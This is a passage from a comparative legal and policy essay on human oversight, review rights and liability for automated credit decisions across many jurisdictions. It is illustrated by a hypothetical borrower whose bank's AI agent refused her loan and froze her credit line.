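The new guidelines already cover AI agents, and Singapore published a separate voluntary framework for them in January 2026. MAS plans to consult the industry on further guidance for agents in 2027. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), a letter to the editor in The Business Times, urged banks to check whether their escalation points still match the risks as agents take on new tasks. For instance, Nadia's bank might have chosen 5,000 when its agent only sent payment reminders, and never reconsidered the figure after letting the agent freeze accounts.

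### How guidance can bind in practice

Supervision is the best-supported route. MAS says in its description of its regulatory instruments that breaching a guideline is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but that a firm's observance of guidelines may affect MAS's overall assessment of the firm's risk. Banks therefore have a reason to comply, as they do in India. Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) describes the new guidelines as expectations that firms "must meet" by October 2027. This overstates their legal force and omits the 2028 date, but compliance staff may well treat the guidelines as mandatory.

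Firms began preparing before MAS finished the guidelines. In March 2026, MAS published a toolkit containing a handbook and case studies, developed by a consortium of financial institutions and other industry partners (Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026)). Their involvement shows that large firms take MAS's expectations seriously, but it doesn't show that a refused customer is any more likely to get a careful review.

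There is also some evidence of voluntary adoption. Computer Weekly reports that the Singaporean bank DBS used PDPC's grid for a model that detects money laundering and chose human-over-the-loop oversight. But the example comes from a government collection, which presumably favoured organisations willing to show what they had done. The example doesn't show how many others used the grid or changed their plans because of it.

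PDPC recommends that organisations obtain information from their suppliers about training data, the variables and weights in a model, and safeguards against bias. An organisation can make this advice enforceable against its suppliers by writing it into their contracts. If Nadia's bank did this, it could sue a software company that failed to disclose which accounts the model used. Nadia would benefit only indirectly, since she isn't a party to the contract and normally couldn't enforce it.

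Procurement can similarly make voluntary guidance binding on the supplier that wins a contract. For example, a public hospital could refuse to buy scheduling software unless a nurse can override it. This works only if the buyer includes the condition and later checks that it is met, and the 2020 framework doesn't require buyers to do either.

A negligence claim would be less certain. Nadia could offer official guidance as evidence of what counts as careful conduct, much as a claimant in China might use the national standard, but she would first have to show that the bank owed her a duty of care when it assessed her application. She might do better to use the guidance in a claim under the data protection law, which already requires a "reasonable effort" to keep data accurate. The framework says that adopting it helps organisations demonstrate accountable data practices, so Nadia could cite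 the bank's failure to follow it as evidence against the bank, although a court need not accept that this failure breached the Act.

### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan also relies on cooperation, but has written this approach into law. Its AI promotion law, passed in May 2025 and fully in effect since that September, requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures but sets no penalty for those that don't. The government can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and offer the businesses guidance or advice. Separate guidelines for businesses recommend considering human judgement at suitable points so that results are fair.

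Nadia could not use Japan's AI law to make a bank there review her application. She could complain to the authorities, and a bank that ignored their advice would risk its reputation and perhaps its relationship with the government. Singapore's MAS probably has more influence over a lender than that law does, because it can judge the lender's controls during its ordinary supervision. Japan's duty to cooperate applies more widely, including to employers that no financial regulator supervises.

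### Speed, proportion and the refused applicant

PDPC revised its framework within a year of publishing it, adding reversibility and the feasibility of human involvement as factors. Brazil's AI bill, by contrast, was still before the Chamber of Deputies almost two years after the Senate passed it. MAS turned its proposal into final guidelines in less than eleven months, but lenders have two more years to put the life cycle controls in place, which delays protection for borrowers.

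Guidance is also easier to adapt to different uses, from a shop's product recommendations to a bank's loan refusals. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong has defended the regulator's principles by saying that firms can apply them proportionately as AI evolves. Tan reports "strong support" for this approach among consultation respondents. Many were presumably financial firms, which would prefer flexible expectations to fixed duties.

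The main objection to this guidance is that a refused applicant cannot invoke any of it. This is only partly true for Nadia, who can use the data protection law because her complaint is about missing data. But, as in India, that law would not help an applicant whose data was accurate and who objected only to how the model weighed it. The organisations most likely to follow voluntary guidance are probably also those that already review such cases carefully.

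The limited right to human review that would fill the gaps in India's rules would also help in Singapore. The government may be willing to go further. In October 2026, the minister Josephine Teo said that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). If those safeguards are just more guidance, an applicant with accurate data will still depend on the lender's willingness to reconsider the decision.

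## Mixed approaches in South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Africa

South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria combine rights, duties and disclosure rules in different proportions, so protections for a borrower who is refused a loan vary widely. In Kenya, the borrower can ask for a new decision that is not made by software alone. Australia's new rule only requires the bank to state in its privacy policy that it uses software for such decisions.

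### A right and a duty in South Korea

Two South Korean laws can apply to the same decision. Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, in force since 15 March 2024, gives rights to the person affected. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, puts duties on companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it.

According to Ius Laboris, Article 37-2 allows a person to ask for an explanation or review of a fully automated decision, and to refuse the decision if it significantly affects their rights or obligations. Korean law is clearer than China's about what happens after a refusal. Legal 500 describes measures such as excluding the person from automated decision-making, processing their data again with human involvement, or giving an explanation. The organisation must also disclose its criteria and procedures where people can easily notice them.

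The bank's choice among these measures affects what Nadia gets. If it excludes her from automated decision-making, the freeze should end, because only the agent's decision was keeping her credit line closed. Exclusion would not get her the loan, though, since somebody would still have to decide on her application. For that, she needs the bank to process her data again with a person involved.

In Prighter's translation, the exception for consent and contracts, which may cover most lending, applies only to the right to refuse. A borrower who has agreed to automated decisions can therefore still ask why the software rejected her application.

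Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act, which takes precedence for automated credit evaluations, suits Nadia better. It lets a borrower submit information that might improve the result, have wrong data corrected and ask for a recalculation. Nadia could send the statements for her second account and expect a score of 641. But no person has to take part in the recalculation, so the Act is better at correcting errors than at giving an applicant a hearing.

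Article 34 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators of "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan screening and hiring, to have a risk management plan and to have people manage and supervise the system. They must also be able to explain its results as far as is technically possible, and document what they did to comply. The Act doesn't give applicants a right to have a person re-examine their case. If a bank buys a scoring model from a software company, the software company is clearly an operator, but the bank might argue that it only uses the product to run its own business. If so, the supervision duty wouldn't apply to the organisation that actually refuses applicants.

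If both laws apply, they can complement each other. Staff who look at refusal rates every week might notice that the model rejects too many self-employed applicants, and Nadia would benefit from the correction without doing anything. They would probably not notice a mistake in a single file, so she also needs a right of her own. The explanation she can ask for also depends on the operator's duty, because a bank can't explain a model that its supplier didn't make explainable.

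The two laws can also work against each other, because Article 37-2 covers only fully automated decisions. If a lender meets its supervision duty by having a clerk approve every refusal, the refusals are no longer fully automated, and the applicants lose their rights under Article 37-2. Applicants keep those rights if the lender's staff only watch a dashboard, because each decision is still fully automated. Korean courts can limit this effect by requiring substantive human involvement before a decision stops counting as automated.

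### The United Kingdom permits what it used to restrict

Until February 2026, the UK restricted solely automated decisions much as Article 22 of the EU's GDPR does. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now lets organisations make such decisions on almost any legal ground if they provide safeguards. Erskine-Fox calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes it as one of the most material departures from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

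Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, still need explicit consent or another narrow justification. An organisation also can't rely on software alone to make a decision if its legal ground for using the data is the new "recognised legitimate interests", which covers purposes such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people.

Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the change removed people's existing right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except where sensitive data is used. The charity also called the bill a potential missed opportunity to improve the safeguards. The first objection has less force for loans than for many other decisions. Under the old law, lenders could often rely on the contract exception, which already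 entitled applicants to human intervention. Employers who screen CVs by software would have found it much harder to show that a contract made this necessary, so job applicants have probably lost more than borrowers.

The new Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Only the last three safeguards depend on the person doing something, so Nadia's bank should have told her about the automated decision without being asked. A letter that gives "credit assessment" as the reason probably does not meet the requirement.

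Article 22C requires "human intervention" but doesn't specify what the intervening human must do. The word "meaningful" appears in the test for whether a decision is solely automated, but not in this requirement. A bank might claim that a second clerk who looks briefly at the same score has intervened. That would be hard to reconcile with the separate safeguard of contesting the decision, since an applicant can't really contest a result with someone who won't look at her evidence. Shoosmiths advises that human review should be timely, meaningful and competent. Ministers could settle the matter, because the Act lets them make regulations on how and when an organisation must provide each safeguard, and on measures that don't satisfy it.

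Shoosmiths also distinguishes two roles for human review in British law. A person's part in making the decision determines whether it is solely automated, and a person's intervention afterwards is one of the safeguards. According to Chambers, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, so a bank's automated refusal is still solely automated even if the bank offers an appeal.

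The rules for the police are stricter in one respect. The police can withhold all four safeguards where, for example, telling a suspect would prejudice an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect doesn't have to request this review, because they can't challenge a decision they don't know about. Refused borrowers do have to request one, even though many don't know that software decided their case.

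The intelligence services have a much looser test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result. If this test applied to banks, the refusal would fall outside the rules because Nadia's clerk had that opportunity, even though the clerk never opened her statements.

Since 19 June 2026, UK organisations have also been required by law to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days and respond without undue delay, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. Nadia can therefore use this complaints process if the bank ignores her request for human intervention, but Article 22C sets no deadline for providing that intervention.

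### Canada grades government systems by impact

Canada's federal government sets stricter rules for itself than for companies. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, is mandatory for federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests. It sets the human role according to the system's impact level.

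| Level | Share of maximum score | Likely effects | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A human must make the final decision |
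| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A human must make the final decision |

The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025. Its earlier proposals, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), still required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and added that humans should review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness and be able to override them. *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide to the amended directive by the consultancy Button, also describes human intervention as mandatory only from Level III. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply.

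The directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision and the software only provides a score or a summary, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. But it binds only about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which Button describes as one of the government's largest users of such software, falls outside it because of the agency's founding law.

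A department finds its system's level by answering the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points in total, and the 41 mitigation questions carry up to 77. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it takes 15% off its risk score.

Suppose the system for a department's small-business loan programme scores 90 points for risk. That is 53% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III, where a person must make the final decision on every application. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points by consulting widely, keeping audit trails and setting up an appeals process, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%. The system then drops to Level II, where software can refuse an applicant on its own. The same mitigation score would move any system with between 87 and 99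 risk points from Level III to Level II.

The case for the discount is reasonable, since a department that tests its data well should make fewer mistakes. But the levels are supposed to reflect how serious and reversible the effects are, and an audit trail doesn't make a lost loan any less serious for the applicant. It would be safer to let good mitigation reduce other requirements but still require a human decision.

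Departments also score themselves, and Button notes that nobody independently verifies the levels, a weakness that reviews of the directive have flagged. This is made worse because officials are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. That is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it can give a department a lower level when it knows less about its own system. Publication offers a partial check. Departments must publish their final assessments, and from Level II they must also either consult an outside expert and publish at least a summary of the findings, or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

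Requiring a human to make the final decision also protects people less than it appears to. If Nadia had applied to this loan programme, a clerk who confirmed her refusal in six seconds would formally have made the final decision. The proposed requirement to check recommendations for accuracy addresses that problem more directly, as does another 2024 proposal that would have departments record complaints and overrides and use them to find faults. At every level, departments must tell people which appeal routes are available, but the directive doesn't create an appeal where none exists.

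None of this helps Nadia with a private bank. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) describes the federal approach to AI in private companies as voluntary. Federal privacy law requires a bank to keep its data accurate and complete enough for its purpose, so she could complain about the missing account. But the law gives her no general right to have a person reconsider an automated refusal.

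### Quebec's right to put one's case

Quebec fills much of this gap for the companies its private-sector privacy act covers. Since September 2023, section 12.1 of the act has required a company that makes a decision exclusively by automated processing to tell the person so, no later than when it announces the decision. If asked, the company must also disclose the personal information it used, the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and the person's right to have that personal information corrected.

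The company must also give the person an opportunity to "submit observations" to a member of staff "who is in a position to review the decision". A call-centre employee who can only relay the refusal would not qualify. The section doesn't expressly require the staff member to reopen the file or reply within a set time, but an employer or lender that routinely ignored observations would have trouble arguing that it had given people a real opportunity to submit them.

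These rights suit Nadia's problem unusually well. She would learn from the notice that software was involved and from the list of information that one of her accounts was missing, and she could raise both with someone who has authority over the decision. Under Brazil's Article 20, she could also discover that the account was missing, but the bank could respond with another automated review.

Nadia may have to argue that Quebec's law applies. Banks in Canada operate under federal law, so a bank could claim that only the federal privacy act governs its lending. A Quebec credit union, which the province regulates, would have a much weaker claim. The lender could also point to its clerk to dispute that the decision was based "exclusively" on automated processing.

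### Australia's duty to disclose

From 10 December 2026, Australian Privacy Principle 1 will require organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The policies must list the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions the programs make alone, and the kinds in which a program does something substantially and directly related to the decision. The duty generally covers federal agencies and businesses with an annual turnover above 3 million Australian dollars.

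Thomsons' *Opening the black box* notes that the duty applies to decisions made from that date, even if the organisation set up the program or collected the data earlier. *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* (Neely, 2026) says that a policy that omits required content can lead to penalties of up to 66,000 dollars, even without a complaint or harm. The national regulator, the OAIC, published guidance in September, which it announced in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026).

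The duty applies widely but requires little. In its earlier issues paper, the OAIC acknowledged that the duty creates "no right to contestability or to request information", and no obligation to notify anyone. Nadia's bank could comply with one sentence stating that it uses software to assess credit applications based on income and repayment history. She would learn that software probably played a part in her refusal, but not what her score was or which account the model had missed.

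The OAIC cites its own research, which found that 89% of Australians think they should have the right to know when their personal information is used in an automated decision that could affect them. This is better evidence for a notice like Quebec's than for a paragraph in a privacy policy, because a policy doesn't notify individuals when software has made a decision about them.

Disclosure can still help people use their rights under other laws. Someone who learns that an employer ranks applicants by software may have reason to look into a discrimination complaint. Nadia could use the privacy principles on accuracy and correction to challenge the missing account. People affected by government decisions usually have more options, including a tribunal review, a court challenge or a complaint to the Ombudsman. Those options existed during Robodebt, the unlawful scheme that used automated calculations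 to demand money from welfare recipients, so they don't guarantee protection on their own.

It is also uncertain how well organisations will comply. In October 2025, the OAIC checked what 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions published under freedom of information law. Only 17% (about four agencies) disclosed that they used automation in decision-making. Another 9% (about two) appeared to use it but hadn't disclosed it there, as they apparently should have. The OAIC couldn't identify any use of it by the remaining 74%. Many of those agencies may not have automated any decisions, but outsiders had no way to tell.

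Western Australia has gone further for bodies covered by its own privacy law, so an Australian can have a stronger claim against a state office there than against a national bank. Since 1 July 2026, these bodies have had to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how they use the software, and let people ask for human intervention.

### Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria

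Three African laws follow European models, though not all the same one. Each gives people a general right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects.

Section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act 2019 has the most detailed procedure. An organisation must notify the person in writing that software alone made the decision, and the person can then ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision that is not solely automated. The organisation must consider any relevant information the person supplies and report the outcome in writing. The notice requirement also covers decisions that fall within the exceptions, so a lender that relies on the contract exception should still have to send a notice.

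Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act is closer to the EU's 1995 directive. If a lender makes an automated decision connected with a contract and doesn't give the applicant what she asked for, it must let her make representations and give her enough information about the logic behind the decision to do so. The section doesn't expressly require a human to consider her representations. The Act protects companies as well as individuals, which would matter if Nadia ran her catering business through a company.

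Nigeria's Data Protection Act 2023 follows the GDPR most closely. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, section 37 gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Unlike Kenya's section 35, it doesn't set out a procedure for written notice, reconsideration and a written outcome.

### Nadia's position in each country

Nadia's remedy for the refusal often depends on whether the clerk's six seconds count as human involvement, a question that the freeze doesn't raise.

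| Place | What she can obtain for the freeze | Whether the refusal gets the same |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | An explanation or review, and a right to refuse if no consent or contract exception applies | Under the credit law, she can submit new data and ask for a recalculation, unless the clerk's click counts as involvement |
| United Kingdom | Information, a chance to make her case, human intervention and a right to contest | Very probably |
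| Canada, outside Quebec | No general right to human review from a private bank | Yes |
| Quebec | Notice, reasons on request, and a hearing from staff able to review the decision, if provincial law covers the lender | Only if the click doesn't count as involvement |
| Australia | A general description in the privacy policy, for decisions from 10 December 2026 | Yes |
| Kenya | Written notice, then reconsideration or a new decision that is not solely automated | Only if the click doesn't count as involvement |
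| South Africa | A chance to make representations, with information about the logic | Only if the click doesn't count as involvement |
| Nigeria | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and a right to contest | Only if the click doesn't count as involvement |

Even the stronger remedies would come too late for the payment that bounced on Saturday. None of these laws expressly requires the bank to reopen Nadia's credit line while someone reviews her case. South Korea's exclusion remedy comes closest, because it could stop the agent's decision from applying to her, but she would first have to discover the freeze, send a request and wait for the bank to act. A quick reviewer could restore the 3,000 on Monday morning, but by then she would also need to persuade her supplier to accept a late payment, and the supplier wouldn't have to agree even if the bank decided in her favour.

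## Who is accountable for an automated decision

Reopening Nadia's credit line on Monday would not compensate her for what she lost while it was frozen over the weekend. To recover those losses, she needs someone to be legally obliged to pay her, and an official text can describe her bank as "accountable" without imposing that obligation on anyone.

"Accountable" has at least four meanings. An organisation may have to answer to a regulator, explain a decision to the person affected, or pay for the harm the decision caused, or one of its employees may be the named person in charge. One can apply without the others. For example, a bank could pay a large fine without telling a customer why it froze her account, and a manager could lose a bonus while the bank owes the customer nothing.

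### Answering to a regulator

The Reserve Bank of India's (RBI) draft guidance makes a bank accountable for the outcomes of all its models (paragraph 8), including those it buys (paragraph 45). According to EconoTimes, the final guidance keeps this rule, and a bank should arrange independent validation of a bought model even when the provider has supplied a certificate. In August, the RBI's governor told bankers that final accountability lies with the bank and not the algorithm, as Raj (2026) reported in *RBI Governor on AI Adoption*.

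The main reason for this rule is that the RBI supervises banks but not most software companies, and the bank chose to use the model. But the provider may be the only one who knows how the model works, so the draft recommends contracts that give the bank technical documentation and audit rights. If a provider still discloses too little about an AI model, the draft says the bank should take precautions such as limiting its use. A large bank can negotiate those contract terms, but the guidance also covers small co-operative banks, which probably have to accept whatever contract a big AI company offers.

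China also places responsibility first on the organisation that uses the data, which can't avoid it by claiming that its algorithm is neutral. In serious cases, Article 66 of the PIPL allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

Singapore's voluntary texts divide the work among more parties. Its 2024 framework for generative AI compares the division of responsibility to cloud computing, where the host and the customer are each responsible for the parts they control. The January 2026 framework for agents asks deployers to settle who does what inside the organisation and with outside suppliers, and to tell users what an agent can do and what remains their own responsibility. This works well for an employee who uses an agent to book travel. Nadia isn't a provider, deployer or user, because the bank's agent acted on her account without her using it. Dividing tasks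 among those three can prevent mistakes, but it gives her no claim when one happens.

### Explaining the decision

Where the law requires an explanation, the organisation that made the decision usually owes it, even if the provider holds most of the relevant knowledge. The RBI's contract terms only partly solve this problem. They are meant to let the bank and its supervisor examine a model, but the bank could fully understand its model without explaining anything to Nadia.

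She may need an explanation before she can claim money, although the bank doesn't admit fault by giving one. Until she learns that the model missed her second account, she can't easily show that the bank used incomplete data.

### Paying for the harm

Data protection laws differ on who must prove what. The rules below are in force, except for most of the Indian Act's duties, which start in May 2027.

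| Place | Compensation under data protection law |
|---|---|
| China, PIPL Article 69 | The organisation pays unless it proves that it was not at fault |
| South Korea, PIPA Article 39 | The organisation pays for a breach unless it disproves intent and negligence |
| Brazil, LGPD Articles 42 and 43 | The organisation pays for unlawful processing unless it proves a listed exemption |
| United Kingdom, UK GDPR Article 82 | The person proves a breach and damage; the organisation escapes if it proves that it was in no way responsible |
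| Kenya, section 65 | Much the same as in the UK |
| South Africa, POPIA section 99 | The person need not prove intent or negligence; the organisation has a short list of defences |
| Nigeria, section 51 | The person can sue for harm caused by a breach |
| Singapore, section 48O | The person proves a breach and loss suffered directly from it |
| Canada, federal privacy law | The person complains to the Privacy Commissioner first, and can then ask the Federal Court for damages |
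| Australia, Privacy Act | The regulator can order compensation after a complaint |
| India, 2023 Act | None |

India has the widest gap between fines and compensation. Under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, the Data Protection Board will be able to fine a company up to 500 million rupees for using incomplete data in a decision, but the money goes to the government. To get compensation, a person harmed by the decision would have to sue under consumer or contract law and face the problems of proof in such claims.

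In China, Article 69 of the PIPL bases damages on the person's loss or the organisation's gain, and lets the court set a figure if both are hard to determine (Prighter, *Chapter VII (Art. 66*). That helps someone like Nadia, who may struggle to put a figure on a lost catering job. Soon after the PIPL was passed, China Justice Observer listed liability for damage caused by algorithms among the points the law left unclear. In an ordinary AI dispute the claimant generally has to prove fault, so Nadia would do better to base her case on the bank's use of her data if she can.

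Under *strict liability*, whoever is liable pays however careful they were. South Africa already comes close to this with section 99, which covers breaches of its rule on automated decisions. In Brazil, the Superior Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that wrongly refusing someone credit because of incorrect or outdated data can make the lender and the scoring company jointly and strictly liable for moral damages, which compensate for distress and lost dignity. Someone in Nadia's position in Brazil could use that ruling today if the court treated an income figure based on one of two accounts as incorrect data.

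Brazil's Congress is considering two further proposals. Bill 762/2026, introduced in February, would impose strict liability for damage from failures of high-impact AI in consumer dealings, according to Demarest's *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026). The summary places this liability on "providers", which in Brazilian consumer law normally includes the company serving the customer, so it could cover both the bank and its supplier. The Senate's more cautious version of Bill 2338/2023 would leave claims under the existing consumer and civil codes, and would have judges shift the burden of proof to the company where the victim can't reasonably carry it.

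The *India AI Governance Guidelines* call for graded liability, under which each firm's liability would depend on what it did, how much risk it could anticipate and how much care it took. This is still a proposal. The guidelines also recommend amending India's main information technology law, passed in 2000, because it doesn't clearly define the roles of AI developers and deployers.

Grading is fair between companies, since a firm that sold a well-tested model shouldn't pay for a bank's misuse of it, but it can be unfair to the person harmed. Suppose the freeze cost Nadia 400, and a court held the provider 60% responsible. If each firm owed her only its own share, she would collect 160 from her bank and have to pursue the software provider, perhaps abroad, for the other 240. Joint liability would let her collect all 400 from the bank, which could then recover 240 from the provider. The committee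 did not specify which it meant. Joint liability seems clearly better, because the bank, unlike Nadia, has a contract with the provider.

### Being the named employee

Some rules also apply to individuals. Under Article 66 of the PIPL, Chinese authorities can fine the people directly responsible for a serious violation up to 1 million yuan and temporarily bar them from senior posts. British banks must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities, and a regulator can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area of responsibility. In Quebec, the person with the highest authority in a company is responsible for its handling of personal information unless they delegate the role in writing, and the company must publish the responsible person's title and contact details.

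The RBI draft assigns each model an owner, a developer, a validator and an approver, whom the bank is to record in an inventory. The owner checks that the model suits its purpose, and the validator must be independent of those who built, own or use it. But each of these can be an "individual or function", so a bank could list "retail credit department" rather than a person for every role where the independence rule allows it. The inventory is for the bank and its supervisor, and Nadia has no right to see it.

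### Does naming a person improve decisions?

The Indian Guidelines call human oversight "essential to maintain accountability", and many official texts share that assumption. The argument is roughly that a named person has power over the outcome and people with such power take care, so naming someone leads to better decisions.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open. The operators thought the valve had closed because a control-room light showed that the system had signalled it to close, but the light didn't show the valve's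 actual position. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

Nadia's clerk is in a similar position. The bank can say that the clerk confirmed the refusal, although the clerk had little chance to find the mistake.

A defender of naming can answer that the bank should give the clerk real power, with fewer files and both sets of statements. The RBI asks for something close to this in its oversight paragraphs. Operators also sometimes deserve blame. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and they also faulted Uber's supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors charged the driver and not the company, so Elish's worry about the company escaping accountability was justified even in a case where the operator was careless.

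It is better to hold accountable the manager who set the agent's threshold at 5,000 and left the weekend unstaffed. That manager never saw Nadia's file but had far more power than any clerk over what happened to her that Saturday, because the harm came from those settings.

The second premise has some experimental support. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flying task with an automated aid. Those held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. It seems to matter a good deal what people are held accountable for, and a clerk whose manager counts cleared files is being judged on speed.

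In lending, a bank can see when a borrower defaults but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Suppose a clerk overrides the model on 20 refusals in a year, and 18 of those borrowers repay while two default. The bank's records connect both defaults to the clerk. If the clerk had confirmed all 20 refusals, the bank would have turned away 18 good customers without knowing it. A clerk who fears blame will therefore try never to override the model. Checking a sample of confirmed refusals would correct for this if clerks also had to answer for those results.

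Naming an accountable person may not be enough, even if that person is careful and has the power to change decisions, because a clerk can't correct an error that the score hides. Once a bank has someone to blame, it also has less reason to repair the model. That risk is smaller where the organisation stays liable whoever it names, as under the RBI's paragraph 8. Naming a person is therefore worth doing alongside the bank's own liability, and it does the most good when that person controls the model's settings, data and staffing.

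### A freeze that follows a provider's update

Suppose the company that supplies the bank's agent updates it. The old version treated a refused loan as a reason not to lend more, and the new one also treats it as a sign that existing credit is at risk. Two nights later, though nobody at the bank has changed anything, the agent freezes Nadia's 3,000.

In India the bank is accountable to the RBI. The draft warns about changes in behaviour from "provider-driven updates" and recommends an impact assessment before any change, a log of versions, and clear limits on what can update automatically. A bank can't assess an update it doesn't know about, so its contract with the provider would have to require notice of updates or let the bank stay on the old version.

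The bank also defines what counts as a *material* change, which sends a model back for validation and approval. If it counts only changes made by its own staff, Thursday's update takes effect without anyone approving it, and the named approver's sign-off applies to a version no longer in use. It would work better to define a material change by how much the model's decisions change. The bank could run 1,000 past accounts through each new version, and if the old version froze 10 and the new one froze 35, it could keep the old version until the approver had reviewed the difference.

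Nadia's best option for compensation is again a claim against the bank. Under China's Article 69, the bank would have to prove that it was not at fault, and "the provider changed it" is a weak defence for a bank that tested nothing and had nobody on duty. A claim against the provider is harder. If the provider only supplied software and did not decide how the bank used her data, Article 69 probably doesn't apply to it, and she would have to prove that it was at fault under the ordinary rules. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees gaps in liability for agents, especially for developers of the underlying models. Brazil's Bill 762 could close part of this gap, but the provider would argue that there was no "system failure" because the agent did what the update was meant to make it do.

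The bank may also ask for leniency. An RBI committee on AI recommended a tolerant attitude to "first time/one-off aberrations", and the Guidelines note this recommendation. The reasoning is that AI systems can cause harm despite reasonable precautions. The bank would have to show that it took such precautions, which would be difficult because the office was empty and the update was untested. Leniency from the RBI would affect only the regulatory penalty, so Nadia could still claim her 400.

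## Whether human review works

Human review is supposed to prevent a wrong decision or reverse it quickly, whereas compensation comes after the harm. For review to work, the reviewer must be able to recognise a mistake. Research on this is mostly discouraging, although specialists seem to do better on tasks close to their own work.

### What a reviewer needs

A meaningful review requires a reviewer with enough time to examine the case, information that could reveal an error, the competence to judge it, and the authority to change the result. The reviewer must also be able to disagree with the software without penalty. If any of these conditions is missing, the reviewer will probably miss errors or leave them uncorrected.

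*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as more a problem of organisation than of screen design. It recommends training reviewers on cases the system is known to get wrong, and showing them the system's confidence level and the factors behind its result. It adds that where managers count the cases reviewers clear, overriding the system should not hurt a reviewer's career.

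Overriding a decision can carry an informal penalty. Nadia's bank requires a written justification for each override, and if writing it takes ten minutes, the clerk loses the time needed for about six other files. Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* calls this kind of arrangement "quasi-automation", in which a person merely rubber-stamps the output of an otherwise automated system.

A bank can test its reviewers by adding files with known errors to their queue. If the reviewers catch only 2 out of 20, the review isn't working, even if every reviewer has an override button.

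### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents that required or recommended human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were passed or proposed laws, eight were policy guidance, and the other ten concerned risk assessment tools used in American criminal justice and child welfare.

Twenty of the documents, including laws or bills from Kenya, South Africa, Brazil and Quebec, restricted solely automated decisions. Twelve of these expressly gave people a right to human intervention afterwards. Another 14, including Canada's directive, stressed that officials must keep their discretion. The remaining seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defined the word precisely.

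Green then compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms. Restrictions on solely automated decisions have little effect on most high-stakes government systems, because a person already makes the final decision. Discretion helps only if people can tell good recommendations from bad ones, and they often can't. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges regularly override risk scores, but often to detain people whom the software recommended releasing. They have also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

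The conditions that policies attach to "meaningful" oversight have not worked much better. Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations and others in which automation bias persisted after training and instructions to check the system.

Green concludes that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe while shifting blame to front-line staff. Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. Agencies could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it.

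The survey is a good guide to what policies assume, but its counts do not represent all countries, because Green found the documents through searches, academic literature and news stories. The conclusion about human ability also has exceptions. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

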